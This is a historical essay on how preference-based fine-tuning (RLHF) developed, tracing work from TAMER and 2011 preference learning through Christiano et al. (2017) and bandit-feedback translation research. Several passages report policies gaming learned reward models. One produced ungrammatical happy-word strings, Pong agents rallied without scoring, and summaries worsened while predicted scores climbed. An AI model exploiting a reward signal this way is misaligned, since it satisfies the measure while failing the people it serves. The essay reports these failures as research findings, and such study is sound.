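# The parallel development of preference-based fine-tuning at AI labs and universities

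## How preference training works and what counts as a multiple discovery

Preference-based fine-tuning, or preference training, is any further training of an AI model on people's ratings or comparisons of its outputs. In its best-known form, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a separate network learns to predict which outputs people prefer, and the model then learns by trial and error to produce outputs that this network scores highly. OpenAI's ChatGPT and Anthropic's Claude both use RLHF (Lambert, Gilbert and Zick, 2023, *The History and Risks of Reinforcement Learning and Human Feedback*).

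Researchers usually trace RLHF to a 2017 paper by OpenAI and DeepMind researchers, Paul Christiano and colleagues, who were motivated by AI safety. In the same years, other researchers were training translation, dialogue and summarization systems on human judgments, mostly to improve the systems' output. It is therefore unclear how much the 2017 paper changed, since someone else might have built much the same thing before anyone needed it. Judging this requires knowing what the method consists of and what it would mean for two groups to have discovered it.

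### From predicting text to following instructions

A pretrained language model is a network trained to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) in a passage. It assigns a probability to every possible next token, and generates text by drawing one token at a time from these probabilities. Multiplying the probabilities of all the tokens in a text gives the probability of the whole text. This training doesn't favour doing what a user asks. If the passage is "What is the capital of Peru?", the model may continue with "Lima" or with four more quiz questions, because web pages contain both. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, the OpenAI paper behind the InstructGPT models that preceded ChatGPT, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) describe predicting web text as a different objective from following instructions.

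The obvious remedy is supervised fine-tuning, in which people write example answers and the model is trained further to imitate them. This works fairly well, and InstructGPT began with it. But *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues, 2020) describes three weaknesses of imitation when the task is writing summaries. The training objective does not distinguish an invented fact from a harmless choice between synonyms. It pushes the model to reproduce the poor examples in the data along with the good ones. And a model trained only to continue human text can perform worse when it has to continue its own.

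It is also easier to judge behaviour than to produce it. Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues (2023), in *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, point out that methods which infer a goal from demonstrations need good demonstrators and struggle to outperform them, whereas people can assess behaviour they could not produce themselves. Many requests also have no correct answer to demonstrate. Lambert, in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, asked two chatbots for a short poem about an optimistic goldfish and printed both results. No answer key can settle which poem is better, as it could for a question about who is president, but a reader can still pick one.

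### The RLHF procedure

RLHF starts with sampling, in which the model produces several outputs for a prompt. Researchers call the model at this stage the policy, a reinforcement learning term for a rule that selects actions, which in this case are words.

People then compare the outputs. In the simplest arrangement, a labeler sees two and picks the better one. Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019), in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, showed labelers four outputs at a time, so they read the prompt once for all four. Ouyang and colleagues had labelers rank between four and nine outputs, which yields between 6 and 36 pairs per prompt. Ziegler and colleagues also tried asking for a mark out of ten, but two competent labelers would use the scale differently, and their marks drifted as the outputs changed during training. Comparisons are noisy too. The InstructGPT labelers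 agreed with one another about 73% of the time, where chance agreement would be 50%.

The comparisons serve to train a reward model, a network that takes a prompt and an output and returns one number. Its makers usually build it from a copy of the language model, replacing the last layer with one that gives a score. Since nobody has told the network what the right scores are, there has to be some link between scores and choices. The link is the Bradley–Terry model, a formula from the statistics of paired comparisons. If output A has score rA and output B has score rB, then

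P(A preferred to B) = exp(rA) / (exp(rA) + exp(rB))

where exp is the exponential function. Take scores of 2 and 1. Then exp(2) is about 7.39 and exp(1) about 2.72, so the predicted chance that a person prefers A is 7.39 / 10.11, or about 0.73. Scores of 12 and 11 would give the same 0.73, because only the difference counts. Equal scores give 0.5, and a lead of 3 gives about 0.95. With four options instead of two, as in the work of Ziegler and colleagues, the sum below the line runs over all four.

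Training adjusts the network so that the choices people really made come out as probable. The quantity to minimise is the cross-entropy loss, which for one comparison is

loss = −log P(preferred output over rejected output)

averaged over the whole dataset. In the example, if the labeler did choose A, the loss is −log 0.73, about 0.31. If the labeler chose B, the loss is −log 0.27, about 1.31, and the next update pushes the two scores closer together or reverses them. Repeated over tens of thousands of comparisons, this gives a scoring function that can grade outputs no person has looked at. Everything afterwards depends on how good those grades are.

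What remains is to train the policy against the reward model. The policy writes an answer, the reward model scores it, and a reinforcement learning algorithm raises the probability of answers that scored well and lowers that of answers that scored badly. All three OpenAI papers used proximal policy optimization (PPO), an algorithm from 2017 that limits how far each update can go. They did not simply maximise the score, however. The objective is

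expected reward − β × KL(policy, starting model)

The second term is the KL penalty. The KL divergence measures how far the policy's output probabilities have moved from those of the model it started from: for each output, take the logarithm of its probability under the policy divided by its probability under the starting model, and average this over the policy's own outputs. If the two models are identical the divergence is zero. The number β sets the price of moving away. (The penalty came from earlier work on dialogue and sequence generation outside this line of papers.)

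Ziegler and colleagues give a formula for the best policy under this objective. It multiplies the starting model's probability for each output by exp(reward / β), then rescales the probabilities so that they add up to one. Suppose the starting model finds A and B equally likely, and their scores are again 2 and 1. With β = 1, the best policy favours A by 2.7 to 1. With β = 10, the ratio is only 1.1 to 1, so the labelers' judgments have barely changed the policy. With β = 0.1, it is about 22,000 to 1.

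That last figure would be fine if the reward model were right about everything. It isn't; it has seen a limited number of comparisons over a fairly narrow range of outputs. When Ziegler and colleagues removed the penalty from a task that called for cheerful continuations of stories, the policy produced strings of happy-sounding words with no grammar, much the same string whatever the story. Stiennon and colleagues measured the less extreme case. They trained a series of policies with different values of β against an early version of their reward model, and asked labelers to compare the results with human-written summaries. With light optimisation the summaries improved. With more, they got worse while the predicted scores kept climbing, and in the end the reward model was anti-correlated with what people preferred. So β has to be small enough for the comparisons to matter and large enough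 to keep the policy where the reward model can be trusted, and nobody has a formula for it. Ziegler and colleagues used 0.1 for summaries of news articles and 0.03 for summaries of Reddit posts. (Their training stopped well short of the ideal policy, which makes such small values less drastic than the arithmetic suggests.)

The cycle can then repeat with new samples from the improved policy, new comparisons and a new reward model. Developers can also drop the reward model and train the policy directly on the comparisons. Kaufmann and colleagues report that hardly anyone did this for a long time, and that interest has revived with language models. This matters for the history because, without RLHF, a different algorithm might have done the same job.

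### What a multiple discovery is

The standard definition of a multiple discovery comes from the American sociologist Robert K. Merton. *Resistance to the Systematic Study of Multiple Discoveries in Science* (Merton, 1963) defines it as a case of similar discoveries by scientists working independently of one another. The discoveries need not be simultaneous, since one scientist may unknowingly repeat what another found years before. Merton took such cases as a sign that discoveries become virtually inevitable when the necessary knowledge and tools have accumulated and enough investigators have turned their attention to the problem.

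Two discoveries are independent in the strict sense if neither discoverer had access to the other's work. *Classics in Historiography of Science*, an essay on Merton, gives the example of Henry Cavendish, many of whose discoveries stayed unknown after his death until other people made them again. Almost no one in machine learning could meet this standard, because papers circulate online as soon as they are finished. A more useful test is whether a group would have done the work if the other paper had never appeared. That is harder to establish, and a missing citation is not enough to prove it.

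Two methods can count as the same discovery under a strict standard, which requires the same algorithm, or a functional one, which requires only the same function. *Is Science Inevitable?* (2025) uses a functional standard, counting papers as the same discovery if they independently displace the same earlier reference. A system that learns from comparisons without reinforcement learning could count as a rediscovery of RLHF under the functional standard, but not under the strict one. The functional standard is the relevant one for someone who wants to know whether AI products would have looked different.

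Merton also made a bolder claim, that "all scientific discoveries are in principle multiples". On this view, discoveries with a single author, which he called singletons, are what John Hedley Brooke describes as forestalled multiples, in which other people were working toward the same result and stopped when they saw it in print. This is plausible for many cases, but it makes the historical record hard to use, because the absence of a rival can always be explained by forestalling and so is not evidence for or against the claim. A real rival shows only that a second group could make the discovery in the conditions that group worked in, not when the discovery would have come without the first group.

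### Four achievements, two meanings of "on time"

People who argue over who invented RLHF are often talking about different achievements. There are at least four, and each could have a different inventor.

Preference-based reinforcement learning lets an agent learn its goal from comparisons, without a programmed reward. Kaufmann et al. date it to 2011, when Akrour et al. and Cheng et al. introduced it independently. If that is right, the idea was a multiple discovery six years before the 2017 paper.

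Demonstrating the method with deep networks is a separate contribution, because a method that works on small problems may fail when the policy and the reward model are both large neural networks. The 2017 paper provided that demonstration on simulated robots and Atari games.

In 2019, Ziegler and colleagues applied preference training to language by fine-tuning GPT-2, OpenAI's language model from that year. They wrote that earlier work combining rewards learned from humans with modern deep learning had stayed within fairly simple simulated environments. They named a summarization paper by Böhm and colleagues as concurrent work with the same basic design. The two papers look like a multiple discovery because they appeared at about the same time, but that doesn't settle whether they were independent of the 2017 paper.

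The last element is a training recipe fit for a product. A laboratory demonstration can use one task and one dataset, but Ouyang and colleagues had to handle whatever people typed into OpenAI's interface, and they trained mainly on prompts that customers had submitted there. They screened and hired about 40 contractors, who wrote demonstrations for supervised fine-tuning (about 13,000 training prompts) and ranked outputs for the reward model (about 33,000). They also found that RLHF made the model worse at some standard tests of reading comprehension and translation, and they reduced the damage by mixing ordinary text prediction back into the training. None of this was a new idea in the way that the 2011 work was. But a company would have had to work it out before it could sell the result, and evidence that the idea was already circulating does not show that a company would have done so.

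"On time" is also ambiguous. It can mean by the date when each step actually happened, which was 2017 for deep networks, 2019 for language models and 2022 for the product recipe. It can also mean by the date when products needed the method, which cannot be earlier than the first language models good enough to sell. The second standard is much easier to meet. Suppose that without the 2017 paper, a university group had demonstrated the method with deep networks in 2020. That would be three years late by the first standard but possibly on time by the second, since ChatGPT only appeared at the end of 2022. The group might still have been late by the second standard, because the later steps took time too. In 2019, the labelers of Ziegler and colleagues favoured summaries that mostly copied sentences from the source, which the researchers had not intended. Stiennon and colleagues responded by using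 larger batches of comparisons and supervising the labelers much more closely. A group that started in 2020 would have had to learn such lessons in less than three years, or with more people.

Independence and timing require different evidence. Citations, acknowledgements, author lists, careers and submission dates help establish whether groups worked independently. Christiano, Dario Amodei and Tom Brown were among the eight people who wrote the 2019 OpenAI paper, and all three had also worked on the 2017 paper, so the 2019 paper cannot count as a rediscovery. The evidence on timing includes when the ingredients became available, how many groups were already working on the problem, when other developers adopted the method, and how much it improved on plain imitation, since a small gain would have given companies less reason to hurry. The availability of the ingredients sets the earliest possible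 date. For example, nobody could have fine-tuned GPT-2 on human comparisons before GPT-2 existed, and Ziegler and colleagues did it within the year. The latest date by which somebody else would have done it has to be estimated, because no record contains it.

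## Learning from human preferences up to the 2017 paper

By the end of 2012, university groups had published most of the ideas that the 2017 paper later combined, though they had applied them to much smaller problems. Their systems mostly played games, steered simulated robots or chose drug doses. As in RLHF, the systems learned from someone's judgments instead of a programmed reward.

In ordinary reinforcement learning, a programmer writes a reward function, which gives the agent a number after each step, and the agent learns to maximize the total. It is easy to write the wrong function. *A Survey of Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning Methods* (Wirth, Akrour and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of a robot vacuum cleaner that is rewarded when its camera shows no dirt, and so can earn the reward by covering the dirt up. In another example, cancer treatment, the designer has to assign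 a number to a patient's death. An infinite penalty breaks the standard algorithms, so the designer has to choose an arbitrary finite one.

### TAMER and live ratings

Knox and Stone (2008) proposed *TAMER* (Training an Agent Manually via Evaluative Reinforcement), a framework that lets people pass on what they know to an agent without understanding how it learns. They tested it in *Interactively Shaping Agents via Human Reinforcement* (2009) with volunteers who watched an agent and pressed one key to approve of its actions and another to disapprove.

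The agent keeps a model that predicts the rating for each action in each situation. When a rating arrives, the agent adjusts the model to shrink the difference between the predicted and actual ratings. It then takes whichever action has the highest predicted rating. If the trainer presses nothing, the model doesn't change, since the trainer may have looked away or decided that the agent is good enough.

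Earlier systems had treated human ratings as ordinary rewards for a reinforcement learning algorithm. Knox and Stone claimed that their explicit model of the trainer was new, and it is a recognisable ancestor of the reward model in RLHF. But a TAMER agent just picks the action its model predicts the trainer will rate highest, instead of using reinforcement learning to maximise ratings over time, on the theory that the trainer has considered an action's long-term effects before rating it.

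In fast tasks, it is harder to match feedback to the action that prompted it. One of the two test tasks was Mountain Car, in which a simulated car must rock back and forth between two hills until it has enough momentum to get out. The car acts about every 150 milliseconds, so it has already done something else by the time a person reacts. Knox and Stone therefore spread the credit for each key press over everything the car did between 0.2 and 0.6 seconds earlier, which is about three actions.

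The other task was Tetris. Nine people trained agents, which cleared about 66 lines per game by the third game. No other method that Knox and Stone compared came close that early. Most trainers stopped giving feedback by the fifth game because they didn't think they could improve the agent further. A genetic algorithm from 2004 did far better in the end, reaching 586,103 lines after 3,000 games. TAMER was a way to get a decent agent quickly. Knox and Stone wanted this because trial and error can do damage outside a simulator (a self-driving car should not learn by hitting barriers). They also wanted people without technical training to be able to teach agents, and at least a quarter of their trainers could not program.

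### From ratings to comparisons

In 2011, two groups publishing at the same conference replaced ratings with comparisons. Akrour, Schoenauer and Sebag, in *Preference-Based Policy Learning*, were interested in swarms of small robots. Simulating a swarm takes a lot of computation, and a human expert can hardly take the place of one robot to demonstrate the task. Often nobody knows in advance what a single robot should do to make the swarm behave well, but an expert who watches two attempts can still tell which was better.

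Their method repeats four steps. The robot demonstrates a policy, and the expert ranks this run against earlier ones. An algorithm then fits a scoring function to the rankings. Finally, the robot tries variations of its policy on its own, picks the one with the highest total of score and novelty bonus, and demonstrates it next.

To score a run, the method first sorts the robot's sensor and motor readings into clusters and records what share of the run the robot spent in each cluster. The score is a weighted sum of these shares. The weights should make each preferred run score at least 1 more than the run it beat, and subject to that they should be as small as possible. Suppose there are only two clusters, "wall ahead" and "path clear". The robot spends 20% and 80% of run A in them, and 70% and 30% of run B, and the expert prefers A. The smallest weights that satisfy the rule are −1 for "wall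 ahead" and +1 for "path clear", which give A a score of 0.6 and B a score of −0.4. The robot can now grade runs that the expert has never seen. (If the expert's rankings contradict each other, the method allows violations of the rule at a price.)

In a maze experiment, the robot reached the target area after demonstrating an average of 39 policies, compared with 140 when the search used the expert's preferences without a scoring function. The expert was a computer program that preferred whichever run got closer to the target or reached it sooner. This made the results reproducible, but they provide little evidence of how well the method works with real people.

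Akrour, Schoenauer and Sebag (2012), in *APRIL*, tried to save the expert's time by choosing more carefully which run to show. The expert only has to say whether a new run beats the best one so far. For each candidate, the algorithm fits one set of weights as if the expert had said yes and another as if the expert had said no. It scores the candidate under the first set and the current best run under the second, multiplies each score by a rough estimate of how likely that answer is, and adds the results. It then shows the expert the candidate with the highest total. The expert was again a program in the tests, which used Mountain Car and a simulated cancer treatment problem. APRIL needed about 15 rankings to catch up with inverse reinforcement learning, which infers a reward from an expert's demonstration and so starts with much more information.

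The same group soon dealt with some of these limitations. In *Interactive Robot Education*, Akrour, Schoenauer and Sebag allowed for experts who make mistakes or lose interest. In *On-board Robot Interactive Training*, they tried their approach on a physical robot, the e-puck, as well as in simulation. In *Programming by Feedback*, Akrour, Schoenauer and colleagues (2014) presented it as a new way to program computers in general. The computer shows the user pairs of solutions, and the user says which is better. From these answers the computer estimates the user's utility function, taking into account that the user may not be very competent, and searches for a solution that scores higher on it.

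The second group at the 2011 conference compared actions instead of whole runs. *Preference-Based Policy Iteration* (Cheng et al., 2011) builds on an existing method that tests an action by taking it and then following the current policy to the end. Testing each available action in a situation gives a ranking of those actions. A learning algorithm generalises from these rankings to other situations, producing a new policy that can be improved in the same way. A longer follow-up paper in 2012, with Johannes Fürnkranz as first author, set out a formal framework for reinforcement learning from preferences. This group's work has no learned reward, so it is further from RLHF than the swarm robotics papers are.

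The reference lists fit the view that the two groups worked independently. The 2011 paper by Akrour and colleagues does not cite Cheng et al., though APRIL discusses Cheng et al.'s method a year later. The groups also had different motives. Akrour and colleagues needed a way to train robots when nobody could write a reward for them. Cheng et al. wanted to join two subfields of machine learning, and *Preference-Based Policy Iteration* (2011) gives one motivation as letting agents learn from more types of feedback.

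### Short clips and better questions

Watching a whole run takes a long time, and the expert's answer doesn't reveal which part they liked. Akrour and colleagues saw the problem, and in 2012 they listed learning from fragments of a run as future work. That same year, Aaron Wilson, Alan Fern and Prasad Tadepalli published a method in which the expert compares short segments. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) says the method assumes that the expert has a target policy in mind and prefers segments that are closer to it. Bayesian inference then gives the most probable target, and the agent follows it without any reinforcement learning. The two segments in a comparison start from the same state, so the experimenter must be able to put the system into any state at will. The answers again came from a program, this time one built on the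 same assumptions as the method it was testing.

In a 2014 paper on what they called active reward learning, Christian Daniel and colleagues used uncertainty about the reward to decide which runs to ask human judges about. The judges gave numerical ratings, which people may not be able to do reliably. Wirth and colleagues point out that such ratings are easy to convert into comparisons.

The survey by Wirth and colleagues is the best single piece of evidence that this was an established field. The *Journal of Machine Learning Research* received it in December 2016, six months before the 2017 paper appeared online, and it extended a preliminary survey from 2013. The final version followed a revision in November 2017, so parts of it may not reflect what people knew in 2016. The survey sorts the existing algorithms into three types, which learn either a policy directly, a model of which option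 the expert prefers, or a utility function that scores each option. For the third type, it describes what is now called RLHF, but without the large neural networks. An expert compares trajectories, an algorithm fits a utility function, an ordinary reinforcement learning method improves the policy against that function, and the new policy produces trajectories for the next round.

### How the 2017 method works

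Christiano and colleagues replaced both halves of this loop with deep neural networks, one for the policy and one for the reward model. Three processes run at the same time, without waiting for one another. The first runs the policy in its environment and trains it by reinforcement learning to maximise predicted reward. The second picks pairs of clips from the recorded behaviour and sends them to a person to compare. The third trains the reward model on all the comparisons collected so far. The person therefore always judges fairly recent behaviour, and the reward used to train the policy keeps changing slightly.

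The person compares two clips, each one to two seconds long, and chooses the left one, the right one, "tie" or "can't tell". A tie counts as half a vote for each clip, and "can't tell" answers are discarded. The reward model assigns a number to every moment of a clip, and the sum of these numbers is the clip's score in the Bradley–Terry formula.

The method departs from the plain formula in one respect, because people sometimes press the wrong key. In the formula, a clip that leads by 10 points has almost no chance of losing, so a single slip by the labeler gives a loss of about 10 and pulls hard on the network. Christiano and colleagues assumed instead that 10% of answers are random:

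P(A preferred to B) = 0.9 × (Bradley–Terry probability) + 0.1 × 0.5

Every clip now has at least a 5% chance of winning, however far behind it is, so the loss from one answer cannot exceed −log 0.05, or about 3.

They also trained several reward models, usually three, on different random samples of the comparisons, and used the average of their outputs to train the policy. To choose which pairs of clips to show people, the system considered ten times as many pairs as it needed and kept those for which the models' predictions differed most. A human answer will add information if the three models give clip A a 90%, 50% and 10% chance of winning, but probably won't if all three give it 90%.

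The experimenters took care that the agents learned only from people. They covered the on-screen score in Atari games with a black rectangle. Many simulated robot tasks end when the robot falls over, and an agent can learn from this that falling matters, so the experimenters removed these endings too.

The method has no KL penalty, which would have served no purpose because the policies began from random behaviour. To keep the policies from exploiting the reward model, Christiano and colleagues collected human comparisons throughout training. When they instead collected all the comparisons at the start, some agents playing Pong learned to avoid losing points but not to score, and hit the ball back and forth indefinitely.

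### Results, including the failures

The first experiments used tasks with a known reward, which the experimenters hid from the agent and used to grade it. On eight simulated robotics tasks, agents trained with 700 human comparisons nearly matched agents trained on the real reward. Contractors supplied the comparisons for six of the tasks, and one of the researchers did so for the other two. Human answers were between half as useful and just as useful as the same number of answers from a program that knew the true reward. On one task, making a four-legged robot walk, human answers worked better than the program's. The people had been told to prefer robots that were standing upright, which turned out to be a useful hint.

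Seven Atari games were harder, even with 5,500 human comparisons:

| Game | Outcome |
|---|---|
| BeamRider, Pong | Matched or came close to ordinary reinforcement learning with 3,300 answers from the program |
| Seaquest | Got near that level with the program's answers, but more slowly |
| Qbert | The same with the program's answers; with human answers the agent never beat the first level |
| SpaceInvaders, Breakout | Improved a lot but never caught up, even with the program's answers |
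| Enduro | Human answers beat the standard algorithm trained on the real score |

Christiano and colleagues suspect that short clips of Qbert are confusing to watch. In the racing game Enduro, the score rises only when the player overtakes another car, which random driving rarely achieves. Labelers gave the agent credit for getting closer to the next car, so it had something to learn from much earlier. Each result with human feedback comes from a single training run, while the other curves average three or five runs, which is one reason for caution.

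The remaining experiments are more relevant to the method's purpose because they involved behaviour with no obvious reward function. A simulated one-legged robot learned to do backflips from 900 comparisons, which took less than an hour of human time. Another robot learned to run on one leg from 800 comparisons, and an Enduro agent learned to stay level with other cars from about 1,300. The researchers gave all the feedback themselves, and the evidence that it worked is a set of videos.

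According to the abstract, people gave feedback on less than 1% of the agent's interactions. In the Atari experiments, they compared 5,500 pairs of clips, each 25 time steps long. Those clips total 275,000 time steps, or about 0.55% of the 50 million for which the agents trained. Christiano and colleagues estimated that one Atari run cost about $25 in computing and about $36 in labels, at the US minimum wage. They concluded that reducing the number of labels further would bring little benefit.

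They also tested the method with parts removed one at a time. In the robotics tasks, single frames were much less informative than clips, and learning from comparisons worked much better than learning from numerical scores. In Atari, neither was consistently better. Choosing questions by how much the models disagreed, an idea with a precedent in the work of Daniel and colleagues, led to worse performance on some tasks than choosing at random.

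### What the researchers claimed and credited

Christiano and colleagues presented their 2017 work as an extension of earlier research on learning from preferences. They wrote that their algorithm "follows the same basic approach as Akrour et al.", citing the papers of 2012 and 2014, and that their way of asking questions closely follows Wilson et al. They also cited Knox and Stone, Fürnkranz et al., and a 2012 paper on dialogue by Sugiyama and colleagues. They said their key contribution was "to scale human feedback up to deep reinforcement learning" and to teach much more complex behaviour. *Leveraging Human Guidance for Deep Reinforcement Learning Tasks* (2019) also described the advance as an extension of earlier preference-based methods to deep reinforcement learning.

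The claim of scale holds up. By Christiano and colleagues' account, the earlier problems had at most four degrees of freedom or were small and discrete, whereas some of their own robots had dozens and their Atari agents learned from raw images. They collected about a hundred times as many comparisons as Akrour et al., but this took less than ten times as much human time because the clips were short. They unfairly describe the earlier work as relying on hand-coded features. The clusters in APRIL came from the robot's own data, and Akrour et al. stressed that the method required no knowledge of the task. The version of the 2017 paper in the conference proceedings doesn't contain the description of hand-coded features.

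Christiano and colleagues' contribution was mostly engineering. A scoring function that is a weighted sum of a few hundred numbers is fairly easy to fit from 30 rankings. But it was not obvious that a deep network could learn a usable reward from a few thousand one-bit answers while the policy kept moving into situations the network had not been trained on. Nobody had shown this before, and they did not get it to work on every game.

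### Where the safety motive appears

Only a few sentences of the paper discuss safety as a motive. The introduction uses the example of writing a reward for a robot that cleans a table or scrambles an egg. It says that a simple reward will often produce behaviour that satisfies the reward but not the person, and connects this to "concerns about misalignment between our values and the objectives of our RL systems". For these concerns it cites Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*, an article by Stuart Russell on supersmart robots, and *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, which Christiano and Dario Amodei had written with others in 2016. The conclusion expresses the hope that powerful systems will serve complex human values.

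Any reinforcement learning researcher could have made the rest of the argument. Many useful tasks have no clear reward function, demonstrations are sometimes impossible, and human time is expensive. Wirth and colleagues begin their survey with much the same complaint about reward functions, and the published version cites *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* for it. Academic researchers had therefore found sufficient reasons to work on preferences without being concerned about advanced AI. But they may not have had sufficient reasons to do this particular experiment, which required deep reinforcement learning expertise and a team willing to build a labeling system for contractors.

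### Other work from 2017

If using deep networks to learn from human preferences was a natural next step for the field, other groups should have been taking it at about the same time. Three projects from 2017 are the obvious candidates.

James MacGlashan and colleagues posted COACH online in January, five months before the 2017 paper, so it cannot depend on that paper. In COACH, a trainer's rating means that an action was better or worse than what the agent usually does. The same action therefore earns less praise as the agent improves, an effect that Knox and Stone had suspected in 2009. COACH uses the ratings to adjust the policy directly, without a reward model, and the original version did not use deep networks. Christiano and colleagues cite it and argue that it could not handle Atari, because the agent learns only in episodes where the trainer is giving feedback and learning a good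 Atari policy takes thousands of hours of play.

At a robotics conference in July 2017, Dorsa Sadigh and colleagues presented a method for learning rewards from comparisons, which they had tested on a simulated car. The 2017 paper had gone online only a month earlier, and conference papers go through months of review, so the work was almost certainly independent. But the reward was a weighted sum of features that the researchers had chosen by hand. What was new was that they designed each question to rule out as many possible weightings as it could, which makes the method a successor to APRIL more than a rival to the 2017 paper.

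Deep TAMER comes closest. Researchers at the US Army Research Laboratory and the University of Texas at Austin developed it, according to Machine Design's *The Future of Robotic Feedback Deep Learning*, and they posted it in September. It replaces TAMER's simple model with a deep network, so a person can train an agent that sees only the images of an Atari game. The 2017 paper had been online for three months by then and may have influenced it. But Stone took part in the work, which extends a framework he had been developing since 2008, so the group would probably have done it anyway. Deep TAMER still relies on live ratings, and its agent still picks the action with the best predicted rating.

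By the end of 2017, one other group had combined deep networks with human feedback, and another was learning rewards from comparisons. Neither had combined all three of deep networks, comparisons and reinforcement learning against a learned reward, and there is little sign that an independent group did so soon afterwards. *Leveraging Human Guidance for Deep Reinforcement Learning Tasks* cites only two papers for extending preference-based methods to deep reinforcement learning, the 2017 paper and a 2018 follow-up by Ibarz et al. Jan Leike, Shane Legg and Amodei worked on both.

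### What priority can and cannot show

The idea of fitting a reward to human comparisons and then optimising it had been in the published literature since 2012 at the latest. Even without the 2017 paper, researchers developing RLHF could have built on that earlier work.

The record is mixed on whether somebody else would have scaled it up. Five years passed between APRIL and the 2017 paper, which suggests that the next step may not have been obvious, but for much of that time it wasn't feasible either. The first deep network that learned Atari games from images dates from 2013, and the reinforcement learning algorithms that Christiano and colleagues used are from 2015 and 2016. They did the experiment about a year after the last of their tools became available, so others had little time to do it first. After June 2017, other researchers could read the result, so the lack of a second independent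 version is what Merton would have called forestalling and proves little.

The method's inventors were the people best placed to scale it up. Akrour and colleagues wrote in 2012 that they would move on to large-scale robotic problems. According to Akrour (2024), *Programming Markovian Policies by Human Feedback*, he finished his doctorate on preference-based reinforcement learning in 2014, then spent more than six years at the Technical University of Darmstadt, where Fürnkranz and Wirth also worked, on robotics and another problem in reinforcement learning. He helped write the survey there, but his main topic had changed. One career is weak evidence, but it illustrates how researchers can have an idea, understand how it works and plan to scale it up, yet not do so for years.

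## Human feedback in machine translation and dialogue research

Before Christiano and colleagues published their 2017 paper, several groups in machine translation and dialogue research were already working on having people score a system's output, for their own reasons. Their systems wrote sentences, so they were closer to modern chatbots than simulated robots and Atari agents were. These groups were good candidates to develop RLHF for language models independently.

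### Reading citations as evidence

Work published before June 2017 cannot depend on the 2017 paper by Christiano and colleagues. For later work, a citation of that paper does not establish dependence, because researchers may cite a paper either because they took a method from it or only to say how their own method differs. Some citations are also imprecise. *Offline Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback in Real-World Sequence-to-Sequence Tasks* (2020) cites the 2017 paper as an example of learning from preferences in summarization, although Christiano and colleagues did not study summarization in it.

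A missing citation also proves little about whether researchers developed an idea independently. They may have heard it in a talk or from a colleague, or read a paper and not thought it close enough to mention.

A more informative test is to remove whatever the later paper took from the earlier one and see what remains. If a group borrowed a formula already in the statistics literature, and its best results don't use that formula, most of its work would probably exist without the earlier paper. Most of the work probably wouldn't exist if the group borrowed the whole design. The same people's work before June 2017 is also relevant, because a group continuing its own work needs no outside prompt.

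### Translation with simulated ratings

Translation systems normally learn from human translations, which are expensive because they require professional skill. Sokolov, Riezler and Urvoy (2016), in *Bandit Structured Prediction for Learning from Partial Feedback in Statistical Machine Translation*, proposed learning from bandit feedback instead. The system produces one translation and receives a score for it, but is never shown a correct translation. (The name comes from slot machines, or one-armed bandits, where a gambler learns only what the chosen arm pays.) They envisioned a user gradually adapting the system to their own needs by scoring its translations.

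The experiments simulated all user feedback. A program compared each translation with a hidden reference and returned a score based on BLEU, a standard measure of how many short word sequences the two texts share. Most of the work that followed used the same kind of simulation.

Sokolov, Kreutzer and colleagues (2016), in *Stochastic Structured Prediction under Bandit Feedback*, compared several ways of learning from this feedback. In the simplest, the system samples one translation from the probabilities it currently assigns. It compares that translation's features with the average over all the translations it might have produced, then shifts its weights away from that translation's features, with a larger shift for a worse score.

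Another version uses comparisons. The system draws one translation from its usual probabilities and one from reversed probabilities, which favour translations it scores poorly. The weights change only if the supposedly better translation turns out to be worse. Sokolov and colleagues argued that people find relative judgments easier to give than numerical ones, citing a 1927 paper by the psychologist L. L. Thurstone. They chose comparisons a year before the 2017 paper did, and for a similar reason.

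The test was to adapt a French-to-English system from parliamentary proceedings to news commentary. The system started at 26.5 BLEU, and training on reference translations from the news would have brought it to 28.3. Learning from single scores reached 26.7 after 370,000 rounds, whereas learning from comparisons reached 27.3 after 115,000. Both methods used simple models that scored translations by a weighted sum of features. Neither used a reward model, so each round required a new judgment.

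Kreutzer, Sokolov and Riezler applied the approach to neural networks in *Bandit Structured Prediction for Neural Sequence-to-Sequence Learning*, which appeared in April 2017, two months before Christiano et al.'s *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*. With simulated scores, the network improved by up to 4.08 BLEU on news commentary and 5.89 on TED talks, while the older models had gained less than one point on news. About one point of the improvement came from subtracting the average of past scores from each new score. This makes below-average translations less probable, whereas training on the raw scores makes even a poor translation slightly more probable if its score is above zero.

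Comparisons no longer did well, adding at most 1.79 points on news commentary and giving no significant gain on TED talks. A network that writes one word at a time would produce gibberish if the probabilities were reversed for every word, so Kreutzer and colleagues reversed them for only one randomly chosen word. This changed the supposedly worse translation only slightly, which may be why the network learned less from the pairs.

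The experiments also show why a reward model would have been useful. The best news system used about 755,000 scored translations before it stopped training. A program can supply that many scores, but paying people for them would be expensive, and the approach was meant to save money.

Nguyen, Daumé and Boyd-Graber (2017), in *Reinforcement Learning for Bandit Neural Machine Translation with Simulated Human Feedback*, tried to make the simulation more realistic. They began with BLEU scores and distorted them in three ways:

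- **Coarseness.** They rounded the scores, since people usually give stars or a thumbs up.
- **Noise.** They added random errors, modelled on 7,200 translations that workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk had rated. A translation with an average rating of 50 could easily get anything from 20 to 80 from one person.
- **Skew.** They raised each score to a power to imitate harsh or generous raters. With a power of 4, a score of 0.3 falls to about 0.008.

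With undistorted scores, one pass through the data improved German-to-English translation by 2.82 points and Chinese-to-English by 1.08, measured on the sentences used for training. Six or more grades worked as well as a continuous scale, and even a good-or-bad score gave at least one point. Noise did the most harm, removing about 30% of the improvement at the level found in the human ratings. Harsh raters did serious damage only in the most extreme case. These results were encouraging for training on real ratings, but the simulated raters still scored similarity to a reference, and their errors were random. The results may not hold for raters who systematically prefer fluent mistranslations.

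Nguyen and colleagues posted their paper in July 2017 and did not cite the paper Christiano and colleagues had posted a month earlier. They could have seen it, but a month is very little time to design, run and write up such a study. They named the April paper by Kreutzer and colleagues as the closest work on translation. Nguyen and colleagues used a version of advantage actor-critic, a 2016 reinforcement learning method that Christiano and colleagues also used, for Atari. It trains a second network, the critic, to predict a translation's score, and adjusts the translation system according to how far the real score exceeds the prediction. The critic resembles a reward model but does not replace the rater, because every update still needs a real score.

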